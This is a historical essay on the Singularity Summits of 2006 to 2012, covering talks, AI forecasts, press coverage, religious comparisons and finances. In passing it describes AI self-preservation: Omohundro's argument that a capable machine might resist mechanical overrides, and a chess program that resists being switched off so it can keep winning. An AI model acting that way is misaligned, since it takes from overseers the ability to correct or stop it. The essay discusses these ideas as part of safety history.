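Jennings had written in *Slate* that he and Rutter were the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to "thinking" machines, but would not be the last. Ray Kurzweil called his talk "From Eliza to Watson to passing the Turing Test". That same month he replied to Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, who had argued that AI was still brittle and the singularity was not near. Kurzweil stressed that most of Watson's knowledge came from documents written for people and had not been typed in by hand.

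He was right that this mattered, since language models also get their knowledge from ordinary text. But IBM's engineers had designed the scoring programs for short factual questions, and the system was hard to adapt to other work. Ferrucci also appeared in New York with a colleague, Dan Cerutti, to talk about commercialising Watson. A cancer centre in Texas later shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million, and in 2022 IBM sold most of its Watson health business. Jennings's prediction about other people's jobs has held up better, though the machines involved work differently from Watson.

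### Had progress slowed down?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in New York that innovation had slowed. In *The Great Stagnation*, an e-book he released that January, he pointed out that the inflation-adjusted income of the median American family more than doubled between 1947 and 1973. Over the next 31 years it rose by only 22 per cent. At the earlier rate it would have risen by nearly 130 per cent.

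Cowen attributed the stagnation to America having already picked its low-hanging fruit. It had settled free land, spread inventions such as electricity and the car to nearly every home, and educated millions of bright children who would once have gone without schooling. These gains are hard to repeat. A country can raise the share of its teenagers who finish high school from 6 per cent to 80 only once. He thought the internet was wonderful for curious people but had created little income and few jobs.

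Median income is an imperfect measure of innovation. If the rich collect most of the gains from new technology, the median can stall even when inventors are as productive as ever. Official figures also miss some improvements in quality, as Kurzweil had told Peter Norvig in 2007. But Cowen's argument is a serious problem for the core claim of Accelerating Change, that each few decades bring more change than the last. Someone from 1950 would have recognised nearly everything in a 2011 kitchen, but kitchens had changed much more between 1890 and 1950.

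Peter Thiel, to whom Cowen had partly dedicated the book, held a similar view. His talk was called "Back to the future", and he had just published an essay in *National Review* called "The End of the Future". As an example, the essay described how ships, railways, cars and aircraft had made travel faster for centuries, until the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor. Thiel made an exception for computers but doubted that they could make up for slow progress in energy, transport and medicine. This fits his 2009 remark that he was most afraid of the singularity taking too long.

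Cowen also debated the stagnation with Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. The institute could have accepted all of Cowen's figures and still expected an intelligence explosion, because that depends on what happens once machines can do the research. Forty years of slow progress by human researchers is little evidence about that. If anything, stagnation makes such machines more valuable, because it suggests that people are running short of ideas they can find by themselves. But it does weaken any forecast of such machines that assumes everything is speeding up.

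Cowen had said in his subtitle that America would "(Eventually) Feel Better", and by the end of 2020 he wrote that the stagnation might be over. In April 2025 he called OpenAI's o3 model AGI. Yet he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, because institutions and people adapt slowly. An increase from 2 to 2.5 per cent would be large but far from explosive, shortening the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28.

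### Yudkowsky's open problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk in New York was the most technical account of Friendly AI at any of the summits. A LessWrong thread, *official videos from the singularity summit*, quotes several items from his list of open problems:

- How should an AI with limited time handle uncertainty about mathematics? It may know all the rules of arithmetic and still not know whether some huge number is prime.
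- How should an ideal reasoner take account of the fact that it exists to make observations at all? Yudkowsky wanted to extend Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses much as Shane Legg's formula favours simple environments.
- How should an AI combine reasoning about causes with reasoning about mathematics? Two identical programs will make the same choice even if neither can affect the other.
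- How can anyone get a utility function out of a realistic model of how a person makes decisions?

Luke Muehlhauser's longer list, *So You Want to Save the World*, includes another problem that Yudkowsky raised in 2011, about an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Before switching the successor on, the AI should check that whatever the successor proves is true. For every statement *S* about safety, it therefore needs T to prove

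(T proves *S*) → *S*

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only when it can prove *S* itself. His proof uses a sentence *P* that is equivalent to "if T proves *P*, then *S*", which logicians know how to construct.

1. Suppose T proves *P*. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence, "if T proves *P*, then *S*".
2. T can confirm that it proves *P*, by checking the proof. Put together with step 1, this means that T proves *S*.
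3. If T can also prove that its proofs of *S* are trustworthy, *S* follows. So T has now shown that if it proves *P*, then *S*. But that is *P*, so T has proved *P*.
4. By steps 1 and 2, T therefore proves *S*.

Now let *S* be "0 = 1". If T could prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, it would also prove that 0 = 1 and be useless. The AI can still vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system, but each later successor would have to use a still weaker one.

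Some readers of the thread were unimpressed. One commenter wrote that getting a utility function from observations was "rather trivial", since economists already infer what people want from what they choose. That works when choices are consistent. Muehlhauser's list cites evidence that people's choices often are not, and says that the existing methods cover only a narrow range of preferences. (Other commenters discussed Yudkowsky's leather vest.)

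Progress on the list was slow at first. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had explained little of its technical agenda and that much of it should stay secret. A month after the 2012 summit, Yudkowsky and three mathematicians spent a week on one problem and estimated that their result was worth one to three papers, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). One of the mathematicians, Paul Christiano, later helped develop the standard way of training language models on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. This is close to what the commenter had recommended. It works well enough to be useful, but a model trained this way learns what people approve of, which may not be what is good for them.

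Löb's theorem has mattered less than Yudkowsky expected, because language models do not choose their actions by proving theorems. The practical question behind it is still open, because a developer that uses one AI to help build the next has no proof that the new one will keep the intended goals.

### San Francisco in 2012

The last summit that the institute ran alone had the broadest programme of any. Linda Avey spoke about personal genomics, Carl Zimmer about viruses, and the psychologist Steven Pinker about the long decline of violence. Pinker had argued in a recent book that the murder rate in western Europe had fallen at least tenfold since the Middle Ages. Although this decline is encouraging, it gives little reassurance about the kind of disaster the institute feared, which would only have to happen once.

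Temple Grandin, an animal scientist with autism, told the audience that some of their projects would need "my kind of mind", meaning visual thinkers. In *Finding the gorilla*, Grossman (2012) reports her example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the emergency generators stood below the level of a plaque on the seawall that warned how high flood water could rise. Grandin thought somebody who pictured the water would have noticed the danger. She wanted mechanical overrides in any future AGI, which is sensible, although Stephen Omohundro's 2007 argument suggests that a capable machine might work against them.

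Julia Galef ran the Center for Applied Rationality, which was separating from the institute. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012* describes her standing in front of a giant picture from the film *Blade Runner*, in which an artificial man is about to reach the end of his short, pre-programmed life. She argued that evolution built human brains to spread genes, but that people can train themselves to pursue their own interests instead. The talk made one of the institute's volunteers cry as he transcribed it.

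Four young people appeared as Thiel Fellows, whom Thiel paid $100,000 each to leave college and work on their own projects. One was Christopher Olah, who later became a leading researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In the session, transcribed as *Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows* (2012), he suggested a better way to talk about technological trends that are only roughly exponential. An ordinary derivative describes how much a quantity *f* gains at a given moment. Olah preferred the multiplicative derivative, which describes what the quantity is being multiplied by:

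*f*\*(*t*) = e^(*f*′(*t*)/*f*(*t*))

If bacteria double every hour, this stays at 2 however many there are. If a nearby radiator makes them breed faster at some hours than others, it fluctuates around 2. He warned that the notation had no special predictive power. Another fellow, Jimmy Koppel, described a program that had fixed more than half of a month's bugs in several open-source projects for a few hundred dollars of computer time. He expected such tools to build on one another in a "massive positive feedback loop".

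Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel prize in economics, opened the second day by video link from New York. In the *Q&A* (2012), he was asked which biases people should watch for when thinking about the singularity, and he named the habit of believing in scenarios. He said people judge a story about the future by whether it is coherent and whether they can think of another. He found the singularity especially appealing as a scenario because it looks inevitable, but added that "inevitable things don't always happen."

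Arithmetic supports him, since a story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, has only a 35 per cent chance of coming true. Yet each new step may make the story more convincing. A story in which AI never achieves much is also a scenario. Kahneman recalled a logic professor who was sure that no computer would ever understand language, and who said, "And by 'never' I mean at least 20 years."

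### Armstrong's study of AI forecasts

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, spoke later that day about how well people had predicted AI. The Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, and 95 of them gave some idea of when AGI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single median date, which he admitted was "a somewhat subjective process".

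According to the transcript of *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong expected the forecasts to be poor before he looked at them. Research on expertise suggests that experts do well when they get feedback, agree with one another, and can break a problem into parts. People who forecast AGI had almost none of these advantages, since nobody had ever built an AGI.

Armstrong also distinguished "grind" from "insight". A film studio can estimate when its next blockbuster will be ready, because enough people working for long enough will finish it. He asked whether anyone could guess when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that needed a new idea. Many forecasters predicted when computers would match the brain's processing power, which is grind, and then assumed that AGI would follow, without accounting for the insight needed to build it.

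Two typical predictions among the 95 could easily differ by 20 years, and the dates showed no sign of converging. Armstrong tested two popular explanations. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", people predict that AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. He compared each forecast with the forecaster's life expectancy and found no such pattern. The other explanation is that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, close enough to be worth working on but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. About a third of the predictions fell in that range.

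*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the paper based on the study, added that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. The comparison with failed predictions is limited because it leaves out the long-range forecasts of recent decades, whose dates had not passed by 2012.

Armstrong urged the audience to be less certain in both directions. His own 80 per cent range for the arrival of AGI was 5 to 100 years. In his column, Grossman reported this as "something like an 80 percent consensus", nearly the opposite of what Armstrong had found.

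The finding about experts was a mistake. Four years later, Grace (2016) noted in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. Sixty-two predictions had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the experts and non-experts in their paper. Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who devised the theoretical agent AIXI, counted as a non-expert.

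Kaj Sotala, the co-author, confirmed that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding followed. In his own post, also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) said he was embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again, using a shorter, edited version of the dataset:

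| Who made the prediction | AGI in 10 to 25 years | AGI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups did differ, and people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic. That may be because they know more, or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. The samples are tiny, so the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would mean that four of the "others" expected a wait of more than 75 years.

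The error does not affect the findings that the forecasts disagree widely and do not support the Maes-Garreau law, or Armstrong's reasons for expecting poor forecasts. The predicted dates still cluster a couple of decades ahead for every group except the "others". The institute therefore overstated the problem when it later added a note to its newsletter saying that the paper's findings "are based on a dataset error".

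In 2012, Armstrong got a laugh by showing how many people over the decades had predicted that AGI was 15 to 25 years away. In that year, the same prediction meant AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2037. That now looks like a reasonable forecast, though people who keep predicting the same interval will eventually make a reasonable forecast by chance.

### Mitchell and Norvig on meaning and data

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, thought AI still lacked something basic. She took the title of her talk, "AI and the Barrier of Meaning", from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell (2020) writes in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* that people understand the situations they meet, but machines do not yet understand concepts as humans do.

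At the summit, Mitchell showed a clip of Watson asking for a *Jeopardy!* category called "Chicks dig me", unable to recognize the joke that the audience saw. She argued that analogy is central to human intelligence because it lets people apply what they know to something new. She had studied under Douglas Hofstadter, and in the 1980s they built Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles with strings of letters. One such puzzle is to change *xyz* in the same way that *abc* changes to *abd*. No letter follows *z*, so the last letter can't simply be replaced with the next one. A clever answer is *wyz*, which treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of the beginning and moves the first letter back instead of the last one forward. Finding this answer requires rethinking the problem, which more examples of the old rule would not teach.

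Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, described what more data could do in a talk called "Channeling the Flood of Data". Google had built its translation service by comparing documents in several languages and calculating which phrases usually matched. That June its researchers had also announced a neural network that learned to detect cats from millions of unlabelled still images from YouTube. In an earlier lecture, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2010), Norvig had said that learning language from data is hopeless with few examples, but that somewhere in the millions or billions "the hopeless suddenly becomes effective".

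Norvig's talk was well timed. Two weeks before the summit, a neural network from the University of Toronto had won ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years most AI researchers had switched to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and in Google's tests the new system made about 60 per cent fewer errors on several major language pairs. In a talk summary from 2018, Norvig was most excited by how far the methods had spread beyond vision and speech.

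Mitchell did not think this removed the barrier. In a 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she was asked whether systems such as GPT-3, which learn by filling in missing words, would master abstraction if they had enough data. "But I don't think so," she answered. Two years later other researchers reported that GPT-3 could solve letter puzzles like Copycat's about as well as students. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis then scrambled the alphabet in the puzzles. People still did well, but the language models did much worse, so some of the models' earlier success had depended on familiar material.

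The models kept improving. In 2025 Mitchell and her colleagues tested newer ones on visual puzzles that require spotting a rule, such as keeping only the largest shape. The best model got about as many right as people did when it was given the puzzles as text. But when the researchers asked for the rule behind each answer, the model relied on accidental features of the pattern more often than people did. Mitchell, now at the Santa Fe Institute, still studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. She used to doubt that such systems could do these tasks, and now argues that a correct answer does not show how the system reached it.

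Her 2021 prediction has fared badly, because by late 2026 the best models were solving abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation. Norvig's confidence in data has held up much better, but the amount of data used gives Mitchell some support. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on roughly 100,000 times as much text, about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). People evidently learn concepts from far less, and nobody has fully explained how.

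## Press coverage and the phrase "rapture of the nerds"

Far more people read about the summits than attended them. Yudkowsky posted the news release for the first summit, which listed three press contacts: Emerson, Todd Davies of Stanford and, for the business press and bloggers, Renee Blodgett. Blodgett was Kurzweil's publicist, which may partly explain why Kurzweil dominated much of the coverage.

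### Reports from the summits

Tom Abate's article in the San Francisco Chronicle ran on 12 May 2006, the day before the first summit, and presented the event as a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. The crowd at the summit was nervous. Chris Taylor wrote about the singularity in Business 2.0 under a headline aimed at entrepreneurs, "Readying a radical business plan".

Fight Aging!, a sympathetic blog, recommended finding the most outlandish position that the facts could support and promoting it "with great fanfare", so that more moderate ideas would look reasonable. This is a sensible tactic for someone who wants the public to accept a few more years of healthy life. It suited the Singularity Institute less well, because the institute wanted people to believe the outlandish position itself.

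The press did get the warning about AI in 2007. Marcus Wohlsen of the Associated Press reported that researchers at the second summit wanted ethical guidelines for AI while there was still time to write them. He also reported Yudkowsky's greatest fear, that a brilliant inventor would build an AI that improves itself, has no morals and turns hostile. In December, NPR broadcast a report by Rick Kleffel called "Artificial Intelligence Enters Brave New World". (The Chronicle had also used "brave new world" in its headline. Aldous Huxley's novel is about drugged and contented people, not dangerous machines.)

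Bailey went much further in his report for Reason, describing Omohundro's drives and a discussion of whether anyone could control such a machine. James Hughes had pointed to the Storm worm, a malicious program that by then had infected more than 50 million computers. It had more computing power than 500 supercomputers and attacked the networks of people who tried to stop it. Hughes suggested treating dangerous AI like nuclear weapons, with only governments allowed to own it. Bailey objected that governments had caused most of the violent deaths of the twentieth century, and that somebody would probably build AI in secret anyway. If so, he wrote, people should "hope for and support" the institute's efforts to build a friendly one first.

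Wendy M. Grossman, who also covered the 2008 summit for the Guardian, wrote about it for the technology site The Inquirer under the headline "Intel's Rattner says the machines will get us in the end". The headline overstated Rattner's prediction, which was that machines would catch up with people by 2050.

*Calling all transhumanists*, a preview of the 2009 summit, compared the singularity to the Rapture, when many evangelical Christians believe Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. The writer was careless with facts. The preview put attendance in San Jose the year before at 1,000, twice the sell-out crowd of 500 that the Daily Grail reported. It also wrongly credited David Chalmers with the idea behind the *Matrix* films, when he had only written an essay about the first film after it came out.

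The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, sent a reporter who blogged throughout the same summit and whose scepticism was more useful. After the host called Kurzweil the reason everyone was there, a few people tried to start a standing ovation, but nobody joined in. The New Atlantis likened his speech to "the king descending after the play" to give his judgment, and noted that he was the only speaker that day to run over time. Kurzweil had also said that quantum effects play no part in brain processes, and then wondered if they might be necessary for consciousness. The reporter asked how they could be involved in one and not the other, which is a problem for anyone who thinks, as Kurzweil did, that brain processes produce consciousness.

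*Revenge of the nerds*, The Independent's article on the 2010 summit, both flattered and mocked the participants. It called the summit the world's leading forum for serious discussion of the future and asked if they were leading everyone towards "nerdocalypse".

### TIME's cover story

The best-known article about the summits is Lev Grossman's "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which TIME published on 10 February 2011, four days before Watson's first *Jeopardy!* match aired. Lev Grossman and Wendy M. Grossman are different journalists. MIRI's page on the series misdates the article to 2010, perhaps because the article describes that year's summit.

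The article opens in 1965, with the 17-year-old Kurzweil on a television game show playing a piano piece composed by a computer he had built. It then explains exponential growth, life extension and uploading. Lev Grossman compared the mood at the summit to a cross between the Davos economic forum and a UFO convention. But he argued that readers should get past their "intellectual gag reflex", because the singularity was "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth".

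Grossman did mention the warning, writing that the institute wanted to make sure AI was friendly and that bringing a superior form of life into your own habitat is "a basic Darwinian error". But the cover carried the prediction that people would become immortal in 2045 without the warning.

Some critics had long thought the press was too kind. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Glenn Zorpette complained about a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles" in the science press. He thought editors could print these stories without embarrassment because many believers had done impressive work, though usually outside neuroscience and biology. Kurzweil is an obvious example. His many inventions gave journalists a reason to listen to him, but the journalists still needed to consult neuroscientists.

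### How much of the warning got through

The Associated Press, Reason and TIME all reported that the people running the summits were afraid of AI, but only Bailey gave readers enough to work out why. An AI that "turns hostile" sounds like one that comes to hate people, and a Darwinian error sounds like competition between species. Omohundro's chess program had no hatred of people and resisted being switched off only so that it could keep winning games. Without an example like that, a reader could reasonably conclude that the danger was a film plot and that engineers could avoid it by not building an AI that gets angry.

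Immortality also drew attention away from the warning because it made a better headline. In 2012, Mic still concentrated on the promise of everlasting life. The institute was partly responsible, since the programme gave little space to Friendly AI.

### Articles about Singularity University

Some of the most widely read articles of the period were mainly about Singularity University rather than the Summit. In June 2010 the New York Times published a long article on the university by Ashlee Vance. The regular course cost $15,000 and the ten-week graduate course $25,000, according to Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*. Peter Diamandis, the university's co-founder, told participants that he aimed to live 700 years. When they chuckled, he assured them he was serious.

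Silicon Valley Watcher picked out other parts of the article, which reported that several early Google employees had each given the university $100,000 and that Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and bring his dead father back. Andrew Orlowski, a British journalist, called the whole thing "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship". The Watcher compared this to the Rapture because only a select few would be saved. But Orlowski's complaint is about money, and a treatment that adds a century of life and costs a million dollars is unfair even if the comparison to religion is wrong.

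The two organisations were easy to confuse because they had similar names and Kurzweil was prominent in both. In Scientific American, Carl Zimmer, who later spoke at the 2012 summit, introduced the university and the summits in successive sentences as parts of one "peculiar movement". He described Kurzweil as "director of the Singularity Institute", but Kurzweil sat on its board and Michael Vassar ran it. The university taught paying students to use fast-improving technologies and told them the future was promising. Readers who assumed the institute held the same views would have misunderstood its purpose.

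### Lanier's "tremendous currency"

In 2011 the Singularity Institute used one of these articles as an endorsement. Its strategic plan opens with a letter in which Vassar quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the "growing Singularity movement". In the quoted passage, Lanier wrote that the movement's ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley" and were "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many influential technologists.

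The quotation comes from *The First Church of Robotics* (2010), a New York Times column in which Lanier attacked what he saw as a new religion. He thought computer scientists feared death as much as anyone else and wanted a way of thinking that gave them an answer to it. In his view, this helped explain the allure of Singularity University, which he accused of preaching, as *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010) records. In the story he attributed to it, the internet suddenly becomes a superintelligent mind and takes over the world. Some believers expect this mind to kill everyone, and others expect it to digitise them so that they can live for ever. Just before the words Vassar quoted, Lanier conceded that all this "sounds nutty when stated so bluntly".

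Lanier did consider the ideas influential, so Vassar could defend the quotation narrowly. But Lanier said so to explain why they worried him, and he was not writing about the institute. A donor who read only the plan would have taken him for an admirer.

Lanier's story also does not match the institute's argument, in which programmers build an AI that then improves itself. Vinge had already listed large networks that "wake up" as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence. Lanier therefore did not invent the idea, but he chose the least careful version available.

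He also made the better argument that people who treat computers as persons come to "think of people more and more as computers". This claim about how technology changes people's behaviour could be true even if every forecast at the summits was right. According to *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, he ended by asking engineers to keep their religious ideas out of their work. The same post objects that the religion he described was not new. In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble had traced it to medieval monks, who hoped the useful arts would help restore the perfection Adam had lost.

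### Where the phrase came from

Journalists usually credit "the rapture of the nerds" to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, but he said in a 2007 interview for Velcro City Tourist Board's *Science fiction and politics* that an Extropian, whom he did not name, had coined it "in a self-satirical article". The Extropians were a group of libertarian transhumanists around Max More, who spoke at the first summit. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the Observer, called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". They hoped to live for ever and wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

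MacLeod changed the phrase slightly for his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, in which a character dismisses the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", as SF Encyclopedia notes. The speaker, Ellen Ngwethu, lives in what Shalizi, in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, describes as a socialist utopia of thirty billion people. She is mocking people who left to become something more than human. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians' mailing list that the book was well written and that "people like us are clearly the bad guys".

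MacLeod was much milder than Ngwethu. He pointed out that the singularity happens in his novel, and he had lent his name to the World Transhumanist Association. He suspected that human-level AI was far harder than its promoters supposed, because people had been saying it was twenty years away for as long as he could remember. He also suspected that the idea of the singularity was a sophisticated form of millenarianism, the belief that some superhuman agency is about to transform life on Earth completely. By 2007, with six summits still to come including that year's, he thought the idea's moment had passed and said it belonged to the years between "the fall of the Wall and the fall of the Towers".

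Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross borrowed the phrase next. They had written two comic novellas about Huw, a man who hates technology and has to serve on a jury that decides which inventions to allow. In *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), Doctorow says they published the pair together as *The Rapture of the Nerds*, "a title we nicked" from MacLeod. They added a third part and published the whole as a novel of the same name in September 2012, about six weeks before the last summit.

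In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, an online discussion that month (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Doctorow described the book's attitude to the idea as "measured ambivalence", and Stross said that uploading everyone to an AI heaven would be "kind of cool". When a reader quoted a New York Times article that credited MacLeod with the phrase, Stross replied that MacLeod said he had got it elsewhere, and promised to ask him again.

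The correction did not spread. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* again credited MacLeod with the first use and called the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic". The phrase was certainly ironic, but it began as a joke believers made about themselves. By 2008, John Horgan was quoting it in IEEE Spectrum as part of his argument that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

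### The religious comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison carefully in *Apocalyptic AI*, a journal article in 2008 and a book in 2010. He studied popular books by Kurzweil and by the roboticist Hans Moravec alongside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found the same pattern in both:

1. The present world is deeply unsatisfactory, above all because people's bodies decay and die.
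2. A new world will soon replace it, and a power greater than any person guarantees this. In the ancient texts the power is God. In Moravec and Kurzweil it is evolution, continued by technology.
3. People will live in the new world for ever, in purified bodies or as minds without bodies.

Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045. The lawyer Smith (2011) compared it to the Rapture in May 2011, after the radio preacher Harold Camping had announced the Rapture for the 21st of that month. Smith wrote that Christians expect "glorified" bodies that cannot die, and that prophets of the singularity promise much the same. He told transhumanists who were laughing at Camping that they were open to the same ridicule.

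Geraci thought popular science books influence what the public and governments support, so their religious content should be made explicit for people to debate. He did not argue that the resemblance to religion made the forecasts false. Horgan went further and concluded from the comparison that engineers should stop indulging in fantasies and work on problems such as poverty and climate change.

To get from Geraci's observation to Horgan's conclusion, a critic needs another premise: people believe in salvation because they want it, whatever the evidence. Suppose that is true of singularity enthusiasts. It is then a good reason to ignore their confidence, but not a reason to think they are wrong. In terms of odds,

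odds after hearing the enthusiasts = odds before × P(they are convinced | true) / P(they are convinced | false)

If you start with a 10 per cent chance that the singularity is coming, the odds are 1 to 9. If enthusiasts are twice as likely to be convinced when it is coming as when it isn't, their conviction raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. If they are equally likely to be convinced either way because they are afraid to die, you stay at 10 per cent. Wishful thinking therefore removes only the 8-point increase. To go below 10 per cent, you need a separate argument about brains or computers, such as those Horgan also made.

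A critic might argue from history that people have predicted the end of the world many times, often with dates, and it has never come. This is a fair reason to distrust dates, but much depends on which predictions you count. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel that ends with a transformed world, and he was right about the bombs. Also, nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would find that every such prediction had failed, however great the danger had been. This second reply helps the institute more than Kurzweil, because people would be alive to see a prediction of immortality come true.

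### The replies

Yudkowsky was answering the charge that the singularity was a religious idea long before the first summit. In December 1996, in a mailing-list thread called "Singularity-worship", he wrote that his views came from his own experience of differences in intelligence, not from "the tradition of the Apocalypse", and said he was pulling rank. In 2000 he wrote "The Singularitarian Principles", in which he insisted that the singularity was not mystical, though a movement with principles and a name for its members was bound to remind outsiders of a church.

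By September 2007 Yudkowsky was annoyed. He added "apocalyptism" to his three schools of thought, the belief of someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article and decides that "crazy nerds" expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing". The gibe is fair to people who dismiss an argument without finding out what it is, but it was harsh on that month's journalists, since Bailey had just explained all three schools correctly. It also does not apply to Geraci or MacLeod, who knew the literature well.

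Kurzweil's main answer was that his forecasts came from data. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that he had not been looking for a substitute for religion and that he began studying trends to time his inventions. This is believable and explains the curves, but it doesn't explain his plan to bring back his father. In the same book, he also says in a conversation with Bill Gates that people need a new religion, so it is fair for scholars of religion to take an interest.

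Ten days after the 2011 summit opened, a blogger calling himself Singularity Utopia (2011) replied in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* that the singularity was "the opposite of religion" because it meant confidence in human powers instead of supernatural ones. He was right about the supernatural, but Geraci's comparison is about what people hope for and how certain they are of getting it. The blogger's choice of the name Singularity Utopia is fairly strong evidence for that comparison.

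The New York Times article that Stross's reader quoted also cites Kevin Kelly of Wired, who said that people who predict a utopia always predict that it will arrive before they die. This part of the comparison can be tested. Kurzweil barely fits the pattern, since he was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity. Stuart Armstrong did not find the pattern in the 95 forecasts of AGI that he studied.

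The comparison also fits the institute differently than it fits its star speaker. By 2007, Yudkowsky gave no date and promised nobody salvation. He expected a careless project to end badly for everyone, including believers. His view therefore lacks Geraci's guarantee and most of the comfort that is supposed to explain the belief. MacLeod's broader definition still applies, because the institute did expect a superhuman agency to transform life on Earth. I. J. Good expected this too and inferred it from a two-sentence argument about machines designing machines, so refuting him requires finding the mistake in that argument.

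## Tickets, sponsors and donations

The Singularity Institute and its sponsors paid the full $110,000 cost of the first summit, according to a comment under *Singularity Summit 2008*. That is about $61 for each seat in the Stanford auditorium.

Most of the evidence about money comes from the institute's Forms 990, the yearly tax returns that US nonprofits make public. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to the returns for every year from 2000 to 2022. *SIAI*, written by a prospective donor, reviews those for 2002 to 2009, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives the main totals from 2010 onwards. ProPublica doesn't separate the summit's costs from the institute's other spending. Its figure for "program services", which includes ticket sales, may also include fees for the rationality courses that the institute started in 2011, so the last two incomes in the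 table could be too high.

| Year | Attendance | Ticket price | Cost | Ticket and sponsor income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Up to 1,800 | Free | $110,000 | Sponsors only | Institute paid the rest |
| 2007 | About 600 | $50 | $101,577 | About $50,000 from tickets | Tickets covered half the cost |
| 2008 | 500 | Paid | More than in 2007 | Tickets, plus a promised match from two donors | No surplus |
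| 2009 | 800 to 900 | $498 | More than in 2008 | Roughly in line with cost | No surplus |
| 2010 | Up to 1,100 | $485 to $685 | Less than income | $158,891 | Small surplus |
| 2011 | Over 700 expected | $585 | Not separate | Up to $282,134 | Unclear |
| 2012 | Over 600 | $635 in August | Not separate | Up to $295,086 | Unclear |

The institute claimed an attendance of about 1,000 a year after five summits had taken place. Counting all the seats at Stanford and in the 2010 ballroom, and taking 850 for 2009, the average is 970, so the claim holds only if both halls were full. MIRI later wrote that the event regularly drew over 800 people, but of the summits that charged for entry, only those of 2009 and perhaps 2010 drew that many.

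### The first tickets

Tickets cost $50 in 2007. *SIAI* dates the first fees to 2008, although it also records summit income from 2007. The mistake probably came from the 2008 announcement, which *SIAI* cites. The organisers warned there that "yes, the registration costs actual money this year", which readers could easily take to mean that nobody had paid before.

Emerson kept the 2007 ticket price low, at $50, to attract a large audience. He said that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. The ticket included two lunches and a Saturday night reception, according to Boing Boing (2007).

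According to the comment on the 2008 announcement, ticket sales in 2007 raised only $50,000. At $50 each, that is 1,000 tickets, but Bailey had put the audience at about 600, and 600 tickets would have raised $30,000. Perhaps many buyers did not attend, Bailey's estimate was low, or the commenter rounded up. On either figure, money from other sources paid for at least half of the event.

A few of the institute's donors could easily afford that. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Thiel's gift alone would have paid for the summit. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers 2009), the Forbes report on the New York summit, put Thiel's donations at "more than $100,000", which is correct but understates them.

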